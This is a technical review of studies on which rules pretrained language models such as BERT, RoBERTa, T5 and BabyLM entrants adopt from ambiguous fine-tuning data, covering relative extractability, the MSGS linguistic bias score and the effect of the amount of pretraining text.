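All the correlations have the predicted sign. They are strong for BERT and RoBERTa but much weaker for GPT-2, and in the final version the correlations for GPT-2 and the LSTM are not statistically significant.

The two columns probably differ because they include different pairs. In the final version, Lovering and colleagues left out pairs for which a model could not reach 90% accuracy on each feature separately. For the transformers, this removed two pairs whose surface cues were very hard to learn. These were probably the pairs from the two filler-gap datasets where the cue was that the nouns are singular, because BERT's code lengths for that cue were 3,421 and 3,200 bits, while no other cue took more than 319. The models could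 hardly rely on a cue that they struggled to learn even with direct training, so these two pairs fit the hypothesis almost automatically, and leaving them out makes the test fairer.

The final version also moves the threshold to an appendix and uses a simpler outcome, the model's F-score averaged over all seven rates. The threshold records only the first rate at which the model passes 0.99 and discards the other results. A model that adopts the target feature early has a high average, so the expected correlation is positive. The correlation between average F-score and relative extractability was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, all significant. GPT-2's result therefore depends heavily on the choice of outcome.

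The LSTM's correlation on the new measure was only 0.14. It could solve just 11 of the 20 target tasks even in isolation, and on most of those it needed a counterexample rate of 50%. The outcome therefore varied so little that relative extractability had little to predict.

### Adoption without any counterexamples

For pairs in which the target feature was clearly easier to extract than the cue, the fine-tuned models labelled cue-only sentences correctly even without counterexamples in the training data. The cue and the target feature predicted the same labels in that data, so nothing in it favoured the target. Lovering and colleagues show this pattern for both BERT and T5.

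Only a few pairs support this result, though. For BERT, relative extractability was above 1 in seven of the 20 pairs. Two of these are the pairs with nearly unlearnable cues, and a third is the dataset without an added cue. The other four are the two agreement datasets with the recent-noun cue and the two filler-gap datasets whose cue is a particular set of words.

The code lengths for BERT also show that a cue can look simple to a person without being easy for the model to extract.

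| Target feature | Surface cue | MDL(*s*) | MDL(*t*) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, simpler version | Particular words | 12 | 150 | 0.08 |
| Negative polarity item | "No" or "not" | 46 | 225 | 0.20 |
| Agreement, simpler version | Preceding noun is singular | 77 | 93 | 0.83 |
| Filler-gap, simpler version | Particular words | 297 | 223 | 1.33 |
| Agreement, simpler version | Verb agrees with preceding noun | 305 | 113 | 2.70 |

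The recent-noun cue is "shallow" in that it ignores the sentence's structure, but to use it a model still has to compare the number of a noun with the number of a verb. True agreement was easier for BERT to learn. This seems plausible for a model trained to predict missing words in mostly grammatical text, since the subject indicates the verb's form and a noun that is merely next to the verb often does not.

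The cues that only require a model to detect particular words are more puzzling. BERT needed 12 bits for one in the agreement sentences and 297 bits for one in the filler-gap sentences. Someone ranking the pairs by intuition would probably have put these two close together, which is a good reason to measure extractability instead of assuming that a cue is easy because it is superficial.

### The ratio compared with either feature alone

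Under the hypothesis, the *relative* extractability of the two features matters. One way to test this is to check whether the ratio of their code lengths predicts behaviour better than either code length alone. The final version of the paper reports the following correlations with average F-score.

| Model | MDL(*t*) alone | MDL(*s*) alone | Ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) | Difference MDL(*s*) − MDL(*t*) |
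|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| LSTM with GloVe vectors | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

For RoBERTa, the difficulty of the cue predicts behaviour almost as well as the ratio does (0.80 against 0.83). For BERT and GPT-2, the ratio predicts it better, but only by 0.14 and 0.18. So much of the evidence for these models also fits a simpler account, in which a model stops relying on a cue sooner when the cue is hard to learn, regardless of how easy the target is to learn.

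The choice of pairs explains part of this. Without the two pairs whose cues are nearly unlearnable, BERT's code lengths range from 12 to 319 bits for the cues (a factor of about 27) but only from 93 to 443 bits for the targets (a factor of about 5). Dividing the cue's code length by the target's therefore hardly changes the order of the pairs. In the published values, MDL(*s*) and the ratio have a rank correlation of about 0.91 for both BERT and GPT-2, so an experiment with these pairs cannot separate the two accounts very well.

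T5 provides a better test because its code lengths vary by similar factors for the cues (85 to 297 bits) and the targets (149 to 537 bits). The cue's code length alone had almost no predictive value for T5 (0.04), which counts against the simpler account. The experiment with number sequences, where only the target varied, also counts against it.

However, the target's code length alone predicted T5's behaviour much better (−0.91) than the ratio did (0.57). Lovering and colleagues claim only that relative extractability does better "in most cases", and T5 is an exception. This matters for the objection that measuring MDL(*t*) indirectly is a small version of the experiment it is supposed to predict. The main reply was that the ratio predicts better than MDL(*t*) alone, which is not true for T5.

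This result depends on which pairs are included and how extractability is measured. When Lovering and colleagues included all 20 pairs, T5's correlations were −0.57 for the target alone and 0.67 for the ratio, so leaving out two pairs reversed which was stronger. When they measured extractability by the area under the validation loss curve, the correlations were −0.88 and 0.84, almost equal in size. There are too few pairs to tell which of these measures is best for any particular model.

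There is still a reasonable case for using the ratio across models. The cue's code length alone fails for T5, and the target's alone fails for RoBERTa, while the ratio and the difference both work at least moderately well for all four transformers.

The difference did better than the ratio for BERT, T5 and GPT-2, and only slightly worse for RoBERTa. This fits the compression model of Marty and colleagues, in which a network switches to the target rule once encoding the counterexamples takes more bits than the *difference* between the two description lengths. Because the fine-tuning sets here were all about the same size, the compression model implies that the difference should determine the counterexample rate at which a network switches. Lovering and colleagues did not design their experiment to test this prediction, and the correlation of 0.96 for BERT comes from about 18 pairs.

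### How much twenty pairs can show

The number of pairs limits the precision of all these correlations. If the 20 pairs are independent, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.93 to −0.58 for BERT's rank correlation of −0.82, and about −0.78 to −0.06 for GPT-2's −0.50. BERT's result would be hard to get by chance, but GPT-2's true correlation could be anything from strong to negligible.

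Even these intervals are too narrow, because the pairs are not independent. They come from three phenomena and reuse the same few types of cue. In BERT, all seven agreement targets took between 93 and 192 bits, while all four targets with negative polarity items took between 220 and 300. MDL(*t*) therefore partly reflects which phenomenon a pair belongs to. If something else about agreement sentences, such as their length or vocabulary, leads models to adopt the target feature, it could account for part of the correlation. Lovering and colleagues say they have not established that the relationship is causal.

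The adoption threshold is also coarse. It can take only seven values, so many of the 20 pairs must tie. A threshold of 1% means that about twenty counterexamples were enough and about two were not, so the true minimum could be anywhere in between. These ties probably obscure a real trend more than they create a false one, because pairs with different true thresholds can get the same value.

Measurement noise also affects the ratio. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), which uses the same ratio to study GPT-2, averages each MDL over five random seeds because the probes' performance varied. The standard deviation of its ratios was between 5% and 20% of their mean. Noise of that size could reorder pairs with similar ratios, and for BERT six of the 20 ratios lie between 0.05 and 0.10. It could not move those pairs above a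 ratio of 1, so the overall trend should hold.

A correlation also does not determine the rate of counterexamples a model needs. Lovering and colleagues do not offer a formula for predicting that threshold from a ratio such as 0.3, and a single formula might not work for all models. T5 generally needed more counterexamples than BERT, even though T5's lowest ratio was 0.19 and six of BERT's were below 0.10. The researchers suspect this is because they attached a new linear classifier to T5 after having trouble fine-tuning it to answer in text, as it had done in pretraining. If they are right, the threshold depends on details of fine-tuning that the ratio does not capture.

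It is also unclear whether models respond to the proportion of counterexamples or to their absolute count, because the training set stayed roughly the same size within each experiment. A rate of 0.1% meant 200 counterexamples in the number experiments but only about two in the English ones.

Comparing models on the same pair would have controlled for differences between the sentences. For the simpler agreement dataset with the recent-noun cue, relative extractability was 2.70 for BERT but 0.75 for GPT-2, so the hypothesis predicts that GPT-2 needs more counterexamples than BERT on the same data. The published correlations compare different pairs within one model, so they do not test this kind of prediction. The experimenters fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 in the same way, but they fine-tuned T5 differently, which would complicate including it in such a comparison.

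Each of Lovering and colleagues' datasets had at most one deliberate cue, whereas natural datasets contain many. The researchers note that their definition allows a cue to combine several features, as the cues based on a set of words do, but they did not test what happens when several cues compete with the target feature. A model that gives up one cue might then switch to another instead of adopting the target feature.

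### When a feature is encoded well enough

Probing studies had usually tested whether a probe could detect a feature more accurately than some baseline, without specifying how large the improvement had to be. Lovering and colleagues propose that a pretrained model encodes a feature "sufficiently" if the feature is as available to the model as surface features of the text are. A model that can extract a word's semantic role as easily as its identity meets this standard, and it needs little or no evidence to prefer a rule based on roles.

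The proposal could explain BERT's errors on HANS. A probe could recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations, but BERT could still adopt the overlap rule if word overlap was much easier to extract. In Lovering and colleagues' terms, one feature may *hide* the other. They did not measure the relative extractability of word overlap and semantic roles, so this explanation extrapolates from their result.

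They also suggest that fine-tuning may fail to bring out a feature that was not extractable enough after pretraining. Their own results show that more counterexamples can often make up for this. All four transformers eventually passed the 0.99 threshold on all 20 pairs, including those with a relative extractability below 0.1, though they needed more counterexamples when the target feature was hard to extract.

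Later work gives a reason to be careful about which classifier is used to measure extractability. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* assigns each feature a single strength score to predict which feature a classifier will learn when several fit the training data. A feature's strength for probes correlated only weakly with its strength for fine-tuned models. Lovering and colleagues avoided this mismatch by leaving the network unfrozen both when measuring extractability and when fine-tuning.

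If relative extractability determines which rule a model adopts, better pretraining should lead models to adopt linguistic rules from ambiguous data by making those rules easier to extract. These experiments cannot test this because the five models differ in design and training objective as well as in how much text they were pretrained on. A cleaner test would vary only the amount of pretraining data.

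## How more pretraining shifts RoBERTa toward linguistic rules

In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on between one million and one billion words, fine-tuned them on ambiguous data, and recorded which rule each one adopted. They also tested RoBERTa-base, a public version pretrained on roughly 30 billion words. The twelve models mostly followed surface cues, even when they could detect the linguistic features. Only RoBERTa-base tended towards linguistic rules, and it still followed the surface cue much of the time.

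### The tasks

The test collection, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, giving 20 ambiguous tasks. It also has nine control tasks, one per feature, whose labels fit only that feature.

| Type | Feature | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Has an irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
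| Linguistic | Has an adjective | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Linguistic | Has the control construction | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Linguistic | Main verb is in the "-ing" form | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
| Surface | Begins with "the" | The dog found a bone. | A dog found a bone. |
| Surface | Exceeds a certain length | The dog found a bone. | The dog barked. |
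| Surface | Contains "the" | This dog found the bone. | This dog found a bone. |
| Surface | "The" comes before "a" | The dog found a bone. | A dog found the bone. |
| Surface | Is in title case | The Dog Found a Bone. | The dog found a bone. |

In a control construction such as "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is both the person who is eager and the person who would sleep. In "Sue is likely to sleep", Sue would still do the sleeping, but "likely" describes the whole event and not Sue. The two sentences have the same word order, so a model can only distinguish them if it has learned what kind of word "eager" is.

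The experimenters took several steps to stop models from solving the linguistic tasks by simpler means. For the verb task, they contrasted irregular past forms with plain present forms because neither has an ending such as "-s" that would reveal the answer. They used different verbs, adjectives and control words in training and testing, so a model could not classify "ran" or "reluctant" by having memorised "slept" and "eager". They also ensured that every word stem occurred in all of the pretraining sets.

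A program generated the sentences by filling in templates from a vocabulary of about 3,000 words, so many of them are odd ("The lawyer was sinking all canoes"). The oddness shouldn't matter much, because none of the features depends on whether a sentence is plausible.

### One set of sentences

The program generated the ambiguous data in sets of eight sentences. The set below has the same structure as one of the original sets but uses different nouns and verbs. It pairs the linguistic feature "-ing" with the surface cue of containing "the". Column *t* shows whether a sentence has the linguistic feature, and column *s* shows whether it has the surface cue.

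| Use | *t* | *s* | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 1 | Those guests weren't denying that this boy who told jokes broke the lamp. |
| Training | 0 | 0 | Those guests denied that this boy who told jokes was breaking some lamp. |
| Counterexample | 1 | 0 | Those guests weren't denying that this boy who told jokes broke some lamp. |
| Counterexample | 0 | 1 | Those guests denied that this boy who told jokes was breaking the lamp. |
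| Test | 1 | 0 | Those rumours that all workers built that bridge were worrying some parents. |
| Test | 0 | 1 | Those rumours that all workers were building the bridge had worried some parents. |
| Auxiliary | 1 | 1 | Those rumours that all workers built the bridge were worrying some parents. |
| Auxiliary | 0 | 0 | Those rumours that all workers were building that bridge had worried some parents. |

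All eight sentences contain exactly one "-ing" verb, so a model can't distinguish them by detecting "-ing" alone. To follow the linguistic rule, it has to identify the main verb.

In the two training sentences, the main verb is also the first verb, so a model could learn a word-order rule that checks only the first verb. The test sentences use a different template, in which the first verb belongs to an embedded clause, so this rule would mislabel both. The cue rule would make the same two errors, but the auxiliary sentences can distinguish the two rules because only the cue rule labels them correctly. The actual training data also mix several sentence types, which makes it harder for any single word-order rule to fit them all.

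Unlike those of Lovering and colleagues, these counterexamples are two-sided, meaning some sentences have only the target feature and others have only the cue.

### The linguistic bias score

Warstadt and colleagues summarise a model's answers on the disambiguating test with the *linguistic bias score* (LBS), which is the Matthews correlation between the model's predictions and the linguistic labels. The Matthews correlation is a standard measure of agreement between two sets of yes-or-no labels. The LBS is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule.

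Suppose a test has 100 target-only sentences, whose correct label is 1, and 100 cue-only sentences, whose correct label is 0. A model labels *a* of the target-only sentences 1 and the other *b* of them 0. It labels *c* of the cue-only sentences 1 and the other *d* of them 0. Then

LBS = (*a* × *d* − *b* × *c*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Four invented models show how the score behaves.

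| Model | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Accuracy | LBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 80% | 0.61 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 95 | 5 | 7.5% | −0.85 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| D | 5 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 50% | 0 |

For model A, the numerator is 90 × 70 − 10 × 30 = 6,000 and the denominator is √(100 × 100 × 120 × 80), or about 9,798, which gives 0.61. Model A mostly follows the linguistic rule and model B mostly follows the cue.

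Models C and D have the same score for different reasons. Model C might be guessing, or following each rule half the time. Model D labels almost everything 0, as a model would if it had learned to label a sentence 1 only when both features are present. An LBS near zero therefore means that a model has no consistent preference between the two rules, but we can't tell from the score what the model does instead.

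### Thirteen models and 3,471 runs

The twelve new models learned from a mixture of English Wikipedia and self-published books from Smashwords, in about the same proportions at every dataset size. The mixture imitates BERT's pretraining text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain in *The MiniBERTas* that parts of RoBERTa's larger text collection were too difficult to obtain, and that they considered BERT's text a decent substitute.

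The experimenters pretrained 25 models with varying settings on each of the three smaller amounts of text, but had the resources for only ten on one billion words. At each amount, they kept the three models with the lowest *perplexity* on held-out text, provided that all three were the same size. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it fills in a missing word. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

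*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) introduced RoBERTa-base. The last column below gives an upper limit on how many text sequences each model processed in pretraining. It is the maximum number of training steps multiplied by the number of sequences per step.

| Words of text | Models | Parameters | Perplexity | Sequences processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 | 45 million | 134–153 | 5–51 million |
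| 10 million | 3 | 125 million | 10.8–11.6 | 5–16 million |
| 100 million | 3 | 125 million | 4.6–5.0 | 16–51 million |
| 1 billion | 3 | 125 million | 3.8–4.3 | 32–127 million |
| About 30 billion | 1 | 125 million | 3.4 | About 4 billion |

The experimenters fine-tuned each model on the nine control tasks and on four versions of each of the 20 ambiguous tasks, one without counterexamples and three in which counterexamples made up 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training set. They repeated this with three learning rates, for a total of 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 267 runs per model and 3,471 runs for the thirteen models.

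### Which features the models could detect

On the control tasks, most models scored close to the maximum for most features, including models with little pretraining. The exceptions were adjectives and the control construction, on which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly.

Warstadt and colleagues dropped a run from the main results if the same model, at the same learning rate, scored below 0.7 (about 85% accuracy on a balanced test) on the control task for either feature. The filter is sensible, but it changes which tasks the averages cover. The averages for the models pretrained on 1 million and 10 million words come mainly from irregular verbs and main verbs, while those for the models pretrained on more data cover all four linguistic features.

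The choice of features also biases the results toward the conclusion that models learn linguistic features early. The experimenters began with a slightly larger set and excluded several features that their models did not encode. One was whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, such as "little" and "big", which only RoBERTa-base could detect in a control task. So at least one linguistic feature required far more pretraining than those in MSGS.

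A follow-up study suggests that the antonym task is not typical. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, probed the frozen representations of the same twelve models and RoBERTa-base for a much broader range of features. They fitted curves to the results and estimated that a model achieves 90% of the possible improvement in probe performance with fewer than 20 million words of pretraining data. About 10 million words are enough for syntactic features such as parts of speech.

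They also tested the models without fine-tuning, using pairs of sentences that differ by a single edit, one grammatical and one not, and checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one. For agreement between words, nearly all of the improvement came between 1 million and 10 million words of pretraining data. Filler-gap dependencies and related phenomena needed more data, with 90% of the possible improvement spread between 1 million and 100 million words.

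### Which rule the models adopted

When the fine-tuning data contained no counterexamples, the models pretrained on up to a billion words showed a clear overall preference for the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base favoured the linguistic rule with any consistency, and many of its runs still ended with the surface rule.

Later work has mostly found the same preference for surface features in models with little pretraining data. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers a competition to pretrain models on small amounts of text, reports largely negative MSGS scores, though some models with unusual designs or training schedules are exceptions.

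The runs with counterexamples show differences among the twelve smaller-data models that don't appear in the fully ambiguous runs. If two models both adopt the surface rule when the data is fully ambiguous, the one that abandons it with fewer counterexamples has the weaker surface preference. The fine-tuning sets had 10,000 sentences, so the three counterexample rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% correspond to 10, 30 and 100 sentences.

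| Words of pretraining text | Counterexample rate at which the linguistic rule overtakes the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch is still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% (30 to 100 sentences) |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% (30 to 100 sentences) |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% (10 to 30 sentences) |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Already partway through at 0% |

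More pretraining lowers the number of counterexamples a model needs. The trend is consistent, but the measurement is rough. Warstadt and colleagues identified the switch from the distribution of scores across all tasks, rather than with a fixed cut-off such as the 0.99 in Lovering and colleagues' adoption threshold, and they tested only three rates above zero. The models with 10 million and 100 million words switch in the same interval, so either the tenfold increase in text made little difference or the interval was too wide to show the effect. The filter makes this comparison harder still, since the models with 10 million words failed the controls for two of the four linguistic features.

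The result for 1 million words is also harder to interpret than the others, because these models had about a third as many parameters as the rest and their perplexity of over 130 means they had learned little about English. Warstadt and colleagues take the result as a sign of a strong surface bias, though some of the scores suggest something else. When the task paired irregular verbs with title case, the models eventually stopped following title case as counterexamples were added, but never adopted the linguistic rule.

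### How the choice depends on the cue

The overall averages hide large differences between the five surface cues. Sentence length had little influence. Most of the models, including ones with much less pretraining than RoBERTa-base, adopted the linguistic rule rather than one about length, even without counterexamples. But the models strongly preferred title case to the linguistic features. The cues based on the presence or position of "the" were in between.

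The pairing of irregular verbs with title case is typical of how the models differed. Models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words reliably adopted the linguistic rule only when counterexamples made up 1% of the fine-tuning data (100 sentences), while RoBERTa-base needed 0.1% (ten sentences).

Warstadt and colleagues were most struck by the tasks in which the cue was whether the sentence contains "the". Although this cue matched the label perfectly in training, RoBERTa-base usually adopted the linguistic rule, which could depend on something as abstract as the form of the main verb. No other model usually did so.

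These differences fit the idea that a model adopts whichever feature is easier to extract. RoBERTa's vocabulary distinguishes upper from lower case, so title case changes nearly every word the model receives. To judge length, the model has to combine information from the whole sentence and learn the cut-off. The sentences in the "the" tasks usually contain about four words of the same type ("this", "some", "that"), so the cue is less conspicuous than one might expect. But this explanation is a guess, because Warstadt and colleagues did not measure how easy their cues were to extract.

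The variation also limits what one can conclude from the averages. Models pretrained on a billion words or less prefer surface rules on average across the five cues, but not when the cue is length. A set with more cues like length would have shown a weaker surface preference and earlier switches. The experimenters warn that MSGS covers too few features to support strong claims about which linguistic features RoBERTa favours.

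### What sets RoBERTa-base apart

The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words matters most for the conclusion because the preference reverses there, but it is also the least controlled step. RoBERTa-base has the same design and number of parameters as the models pretrained on 10 million to 1 billion words, so size cannot explain the difference. However, other things changed besides the amount of text.

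The sources of the text were different. Liu and colleagues used 160 gigabytes from five collections. Wikipedia and books made up only 16 gigabytes, and the rest was news, web pages and story-like text. News and web pages contain many headlines, so RoBERTa-base may have had more chance to learn that title case is formatting and has little to do with a sentence's meaning. Nobody has tested this explanation, but there is other evidence that the kind of text matters. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) cites a study by Mueller and Linzen (2023) in which pretraining on speech addressed to children gave models a better bias for learning hierarchical syntax than standard pretraining text did.

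RoBERTa-base also trained for much longer. By the upper limits in the table above, it processed roughly 30 times as many sequences as the most heavily trained billion-word model, and about 80 and 130 times as many as the other two. Longer training can improve a model even when the text stays the same. Liu and colleagues found that training a larger version of RoBERTa on ten times as much text, for the same number of steps, raised its MNLI accuracy from 89.0% to 89.3%. Training for five times as many steps on that larger text then raised it to 90.2%. MNLI accuracy does not measure which rule a model adopts from ambiguous data, so these figures show only that more text and longer training can have separate effects.

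Finally, RoBERTa-base is a single model. Three models were pretrained on each smaller amount of text, which gives nine runs for every task and counterexample rate. RoBERTa-base has three runs, which differ only in the learning rate used in fine-tuning. McCoy, Frank and Linzen's networks varied widely in which rule they followed, even within the same type. Pretraining may make models more consistent, but a second RoBERTa-base could still have had a noticeably weaker or stronger linguistic preference.

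Warstadt and colleagues are therefore right that RoBERTa-base acquired its preference in pretraining, since models with the same design lack it. But the experiment does not show that the quantity of text caused the preference. A cleaner comparison would use several models trained on 30 billion words of Wikipedia-like text and books, but Wikipedia and BERT's book collection together contain only about 3.3 billion.

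The comparisons between models trained on up to a billion words are better controlled. From 10 million words upwards, these models share the same design, size and type of text. The amount of training still varied, but two of the three 100-million-word models had the same maximum number of training steps and the same batch size as two of the three billion-word models. Longer training alone therefore can't easily explain why the billion-word models needed fewer counterexamples to switch to linguistic rules. This is the study's best evidence that more text weakens the preference for surface rules, although it doesn't show the models adopting linguistic rules without counterexamples.

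### Features early, preferences late

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to represent linguistic features from relatively little pretraining text, but learns only much later to favor these features over surface cues when it generalizes. They argue that most of the pretraining needed for a linguistic bias goes toward learning this preference.

In these experiments, RoBERTa needed far more pretraining text to prefer linguistic features than to learn them. Models pretrained on 10 million words passed the controls for irregular verbs and main verbs, but models pretrained on 1 billion words still preferred surface rules overall. The follow-up study's probing results support this, since most of the improvement in feature detection occurred by 100 million words. It is therefore fairly certain that RoBERTa learns common grammatical features before it prefers them. The amount of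 text needed for the preference is much less certain, because the estimate of more than a billion words depends on RoBERTa-base and on the choice of cues.

They drew two practical lessons from this in 2020. Developers could expect better generalization from pretraining on increasingly large collections of text, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. But if models already have the useful features early on, a better design or pretraining task might teach them to use those features with less text.

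Warstadt and colleagues also offer a historical explanation. Language models had existed for many years before pretraining led to major successes on language-understanding tasks, and the first models to achieve them, such as ELMo and BERT, used about as much text as RoBERTa needs to begin showing a linguistic bias. Earlier models may have been below a crucial threshold. This is an interesting suggestion, but the evidence is thin. ELMo learned from only about a billion words, and at that amount the RoBERTa models still had a surface preference. (ELMo has a different design, so its threshold could be lower.)

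Zhang and colleagues also offer a competing explanation in the follow-up study. When they fine-tuned the same models on five standard language-understanding tasks, performance on most tasks improved fastest beyond a billion words of pretraining data and showed little sign of levelling off at 30 billion. They attribute much of this improvement to other kinds of knowledge, such as common sense. In their probing tests, the one task designed to require common sense improved significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. A model could therefore get better at understanding language at this scale without changing which rules it prefers. Neither study tested how much each factor contributes.

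The probing results also make it less clear that features are learned early and preferences late. Zhang and colleagues measured MDL as well as final performance, and most of the reduction in code length came before 100 million words. But when they subtracted the final probe's loss, the remaining code length, which reflects the effort of learning, began to fall on many tasks only with large amounts of pretraining text. The pattern was too inconsistent for them to draw a conclusion. If it is real, linguistic features keep getting easier to extract long after a probe can detect them, and the late change in preference might be a change in extractability.

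## Other tests of what pretraining contributes

RoBERTa-base was the only model in Warstadt and colleagues' study that tended to adopt linguistic rules, so their conclusion needs support from other models and tasks. Some later researchers ran MSGS on newly pretrained models. Others had models rewrite sentences, for example as questions, after training on examples that fit both a word-order rule and a structural one.

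### MSGS in the BabyLM Challenge

The 2023 BabyLM Challenge limited entrants to 100 million words of pretraining text, or 10 million in one track. The organizers chose 100 million as an upper estimate of what a child hears by about age 12. They supplied the text, about 56% of which was transcribed or scripted speech. They kept MSGS hidden until two weeks before the results deadline so that entrants could not tailor their models to it.

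The challenge used six of the 20 feature pairs and no counterexamples. The linguistic features were the control construction, an "-ing" main verb and the presence of an adjective. The cues were whether the sentence contains "the" and whether "the" comes before "a". *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* gives the following linguistic bias scores.

| Model | Pretraining text | Average LBS | Highest pair | Lowest pair |
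|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.24 | 0.88 | −0.35 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.10 | 0.97 | −0.53 |
| ELC-BERT, smaller version | 10 million words | −0.01 | 0.95 | −0.71 |
| Boot-BERT | 100 million words | −0.22 | 0.96 | −0.99 |
| OPT, the organizers' baseline | 100 million words | −0.39 | 0.35 | −0.99 |
| RoBERTa-base | About 30 billion words | −0.37 | 0.46 | −0.95 |
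| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 2 trillion tokens | −0.24 | 0.93 | −0.96 |

The challenge's main results list higher MSGS scores, such as 0.47 for ELC-BERT and 0.58 for Contextualizer. Those averages include five control tasks, which don't measure a preference.

Only Contextualizer and the larger ELC-BERT had positive averages, and both were trained unusually long for the amount of text. Contextualizer's developers recombined passages from different sources 40 times, which produced as many training samples as a four-billion-word collection would. The larger ELC-BERT was trained for more than 450 passes through its text. Long training may therefore partly make up for having a small collection. It is not enough by itself, because Boot-BERT came from the same family of heavily trained models as ELC-BERT and scored −0.22.

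The scores for the two models pretrained on the most text are harder to reconcile with the original study. RoBERTa-base favoured linguistic rules in that study but averaged −0.37 here. When the cue was the presence of "the", it still preferred the control construction (0.46) and adjectives (0.36), but it almost always used the cue rather than the main verb (−0.95). Llama 2 has far more parameters and was pretrained on far more text, but its preference also switched from one pair to another.

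The two averages for RoBERTa-base are not directly comparable. The challenge left out sentence length and irregular verbs, which tend to produce linguistic choices, but also title case and an initial "the", which tend to produce surface choices. Its table also gives a single score for each pair, with no indication of how much that score would vary between fine-tuning runs.

### How much the scores vary

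*Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023) introduces ELC-BERT, a transformer in which each layer receives a learned mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers instead of their plain sum. Charpentier and Samuel fine-tuned the model nine times for each feature pair, with three random seeds at each of three learning rates.

The larger ELC-BERT averaged −0.26 over these runs, compared with 0.10 in the challenge's table, and the smaller one averaged −0.45, compared with −0.01. In total, Charpentier and Samuel tested 13 models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words, including the organizers' baselines and three variants of ELC-BERT. All the averages were negative. Contextualizer is therefore the only model in the table above that may have gained an overall linguistic preference from so little text, and its score has no reported measure of variation.

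The pair that set the main verb against the presence of "the" shows how unstable a single score can be. ELC-BERT scored 0.71 on it in the challenge but averaged −0.01 over the nine runs, with a standard deviation of 0.88. Scores range from −1 to 1, so most of the runs must have ended near one extreme or the other. The same pretrained model, fine-tuned on the same ambiguous data, learned the main-verb rule in some runs and the rule about "the" in others, so an average near zero can reflect strong preferences that cancel out. The published figures combine seeds and learning rates, so they don't show which mattered more.

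One pair, which set the main verb against the order of "the" and "a", did produce a more consistent linguistic preference. The table compares four models pretrained on 100 million words and includes their scores on the control task for the cue. ELC-BERT modifies the LTG-BERT design, and its normalized variant rescales the layers' outputs to the same size before mixing them.

| Model | Control score for the cue | LBS for this pair |
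|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa baseline | 0.92 | −0.89 |
| LTG-BERT | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| ELC-BERT | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| ELC-BERT, normalized | 0.99 | 0.65 |

LTG-BERT's positive score is weak evidence, because the model had trouble learning the cue even when nothing else predicted the label. Warstadt and colleagues would have excluded such runs, since they required a control score of at least 0.7. But normalized ELC-BERT learned the cue almost perfectly and still preferred the main verb. So, at least for this pair, 100 million words can be enough for a model to prefer a linguistic feature to a cue it can use.

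The missing filter also affects the overall averages. Seven of the eight models trained on 100 million words scored below 0.7 on the control task for adjectives, and adjectives appear in two of the six pairs. Without those two pairs, normalized ELC-BERT's average would rise from −0.13 to about zero. Some of the apparent surface preference in the BabyLM results therefore comes from models failing to learn the linguistic feature.

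Nearly all the models detected the "-ing" main verb perfectly, yet most still preferred the presence of "the", so the ability to detect a feature does not fully explain which one a model prefers. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) found a similar gap in *Mini Minds*, where two small challenge entries scored above 0.9 on most control tasks but lower on the ambiguous ones.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that later BabyLM challenges dropped MSGS, but they don't give a reason. The variation between runs would have been a good reason, because MSGS counted for 20% of a model's total score in 2023 and a lucky run could have changed the ranking.

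### A larger set of runs

In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) tested whether a model learns more syntax if it doesn't have to memorise facts. They pretrained their models to fill in missing words in Wikipedia passages. Some of the models could also consult a paraphrase of the complete passage, which imitates a system that retrieves relevant documents. After pretraining, they removed the paraphrases and tested the language model alone. They used all 20 feature pairs and fine-tuned each model 20 times per pair, with five seeds and four learning rates.

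The pretraining text was about 400 million words long. The table gives the average LBS for each surface cue, with BERT-base for comparison.

| Surface cue | 9 million parameters, no retrieval | 98 million parameters, no retrieval | 98 million parameters, with retrieval | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| "The" comes before "a" | −0.42 | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.05 |
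| Contains "the" | −0.79 | −0.63 | −0.30 | 0.28 |
| Begins with "the" | −1.00 | −0.95 | −1.00 | −0.55 |
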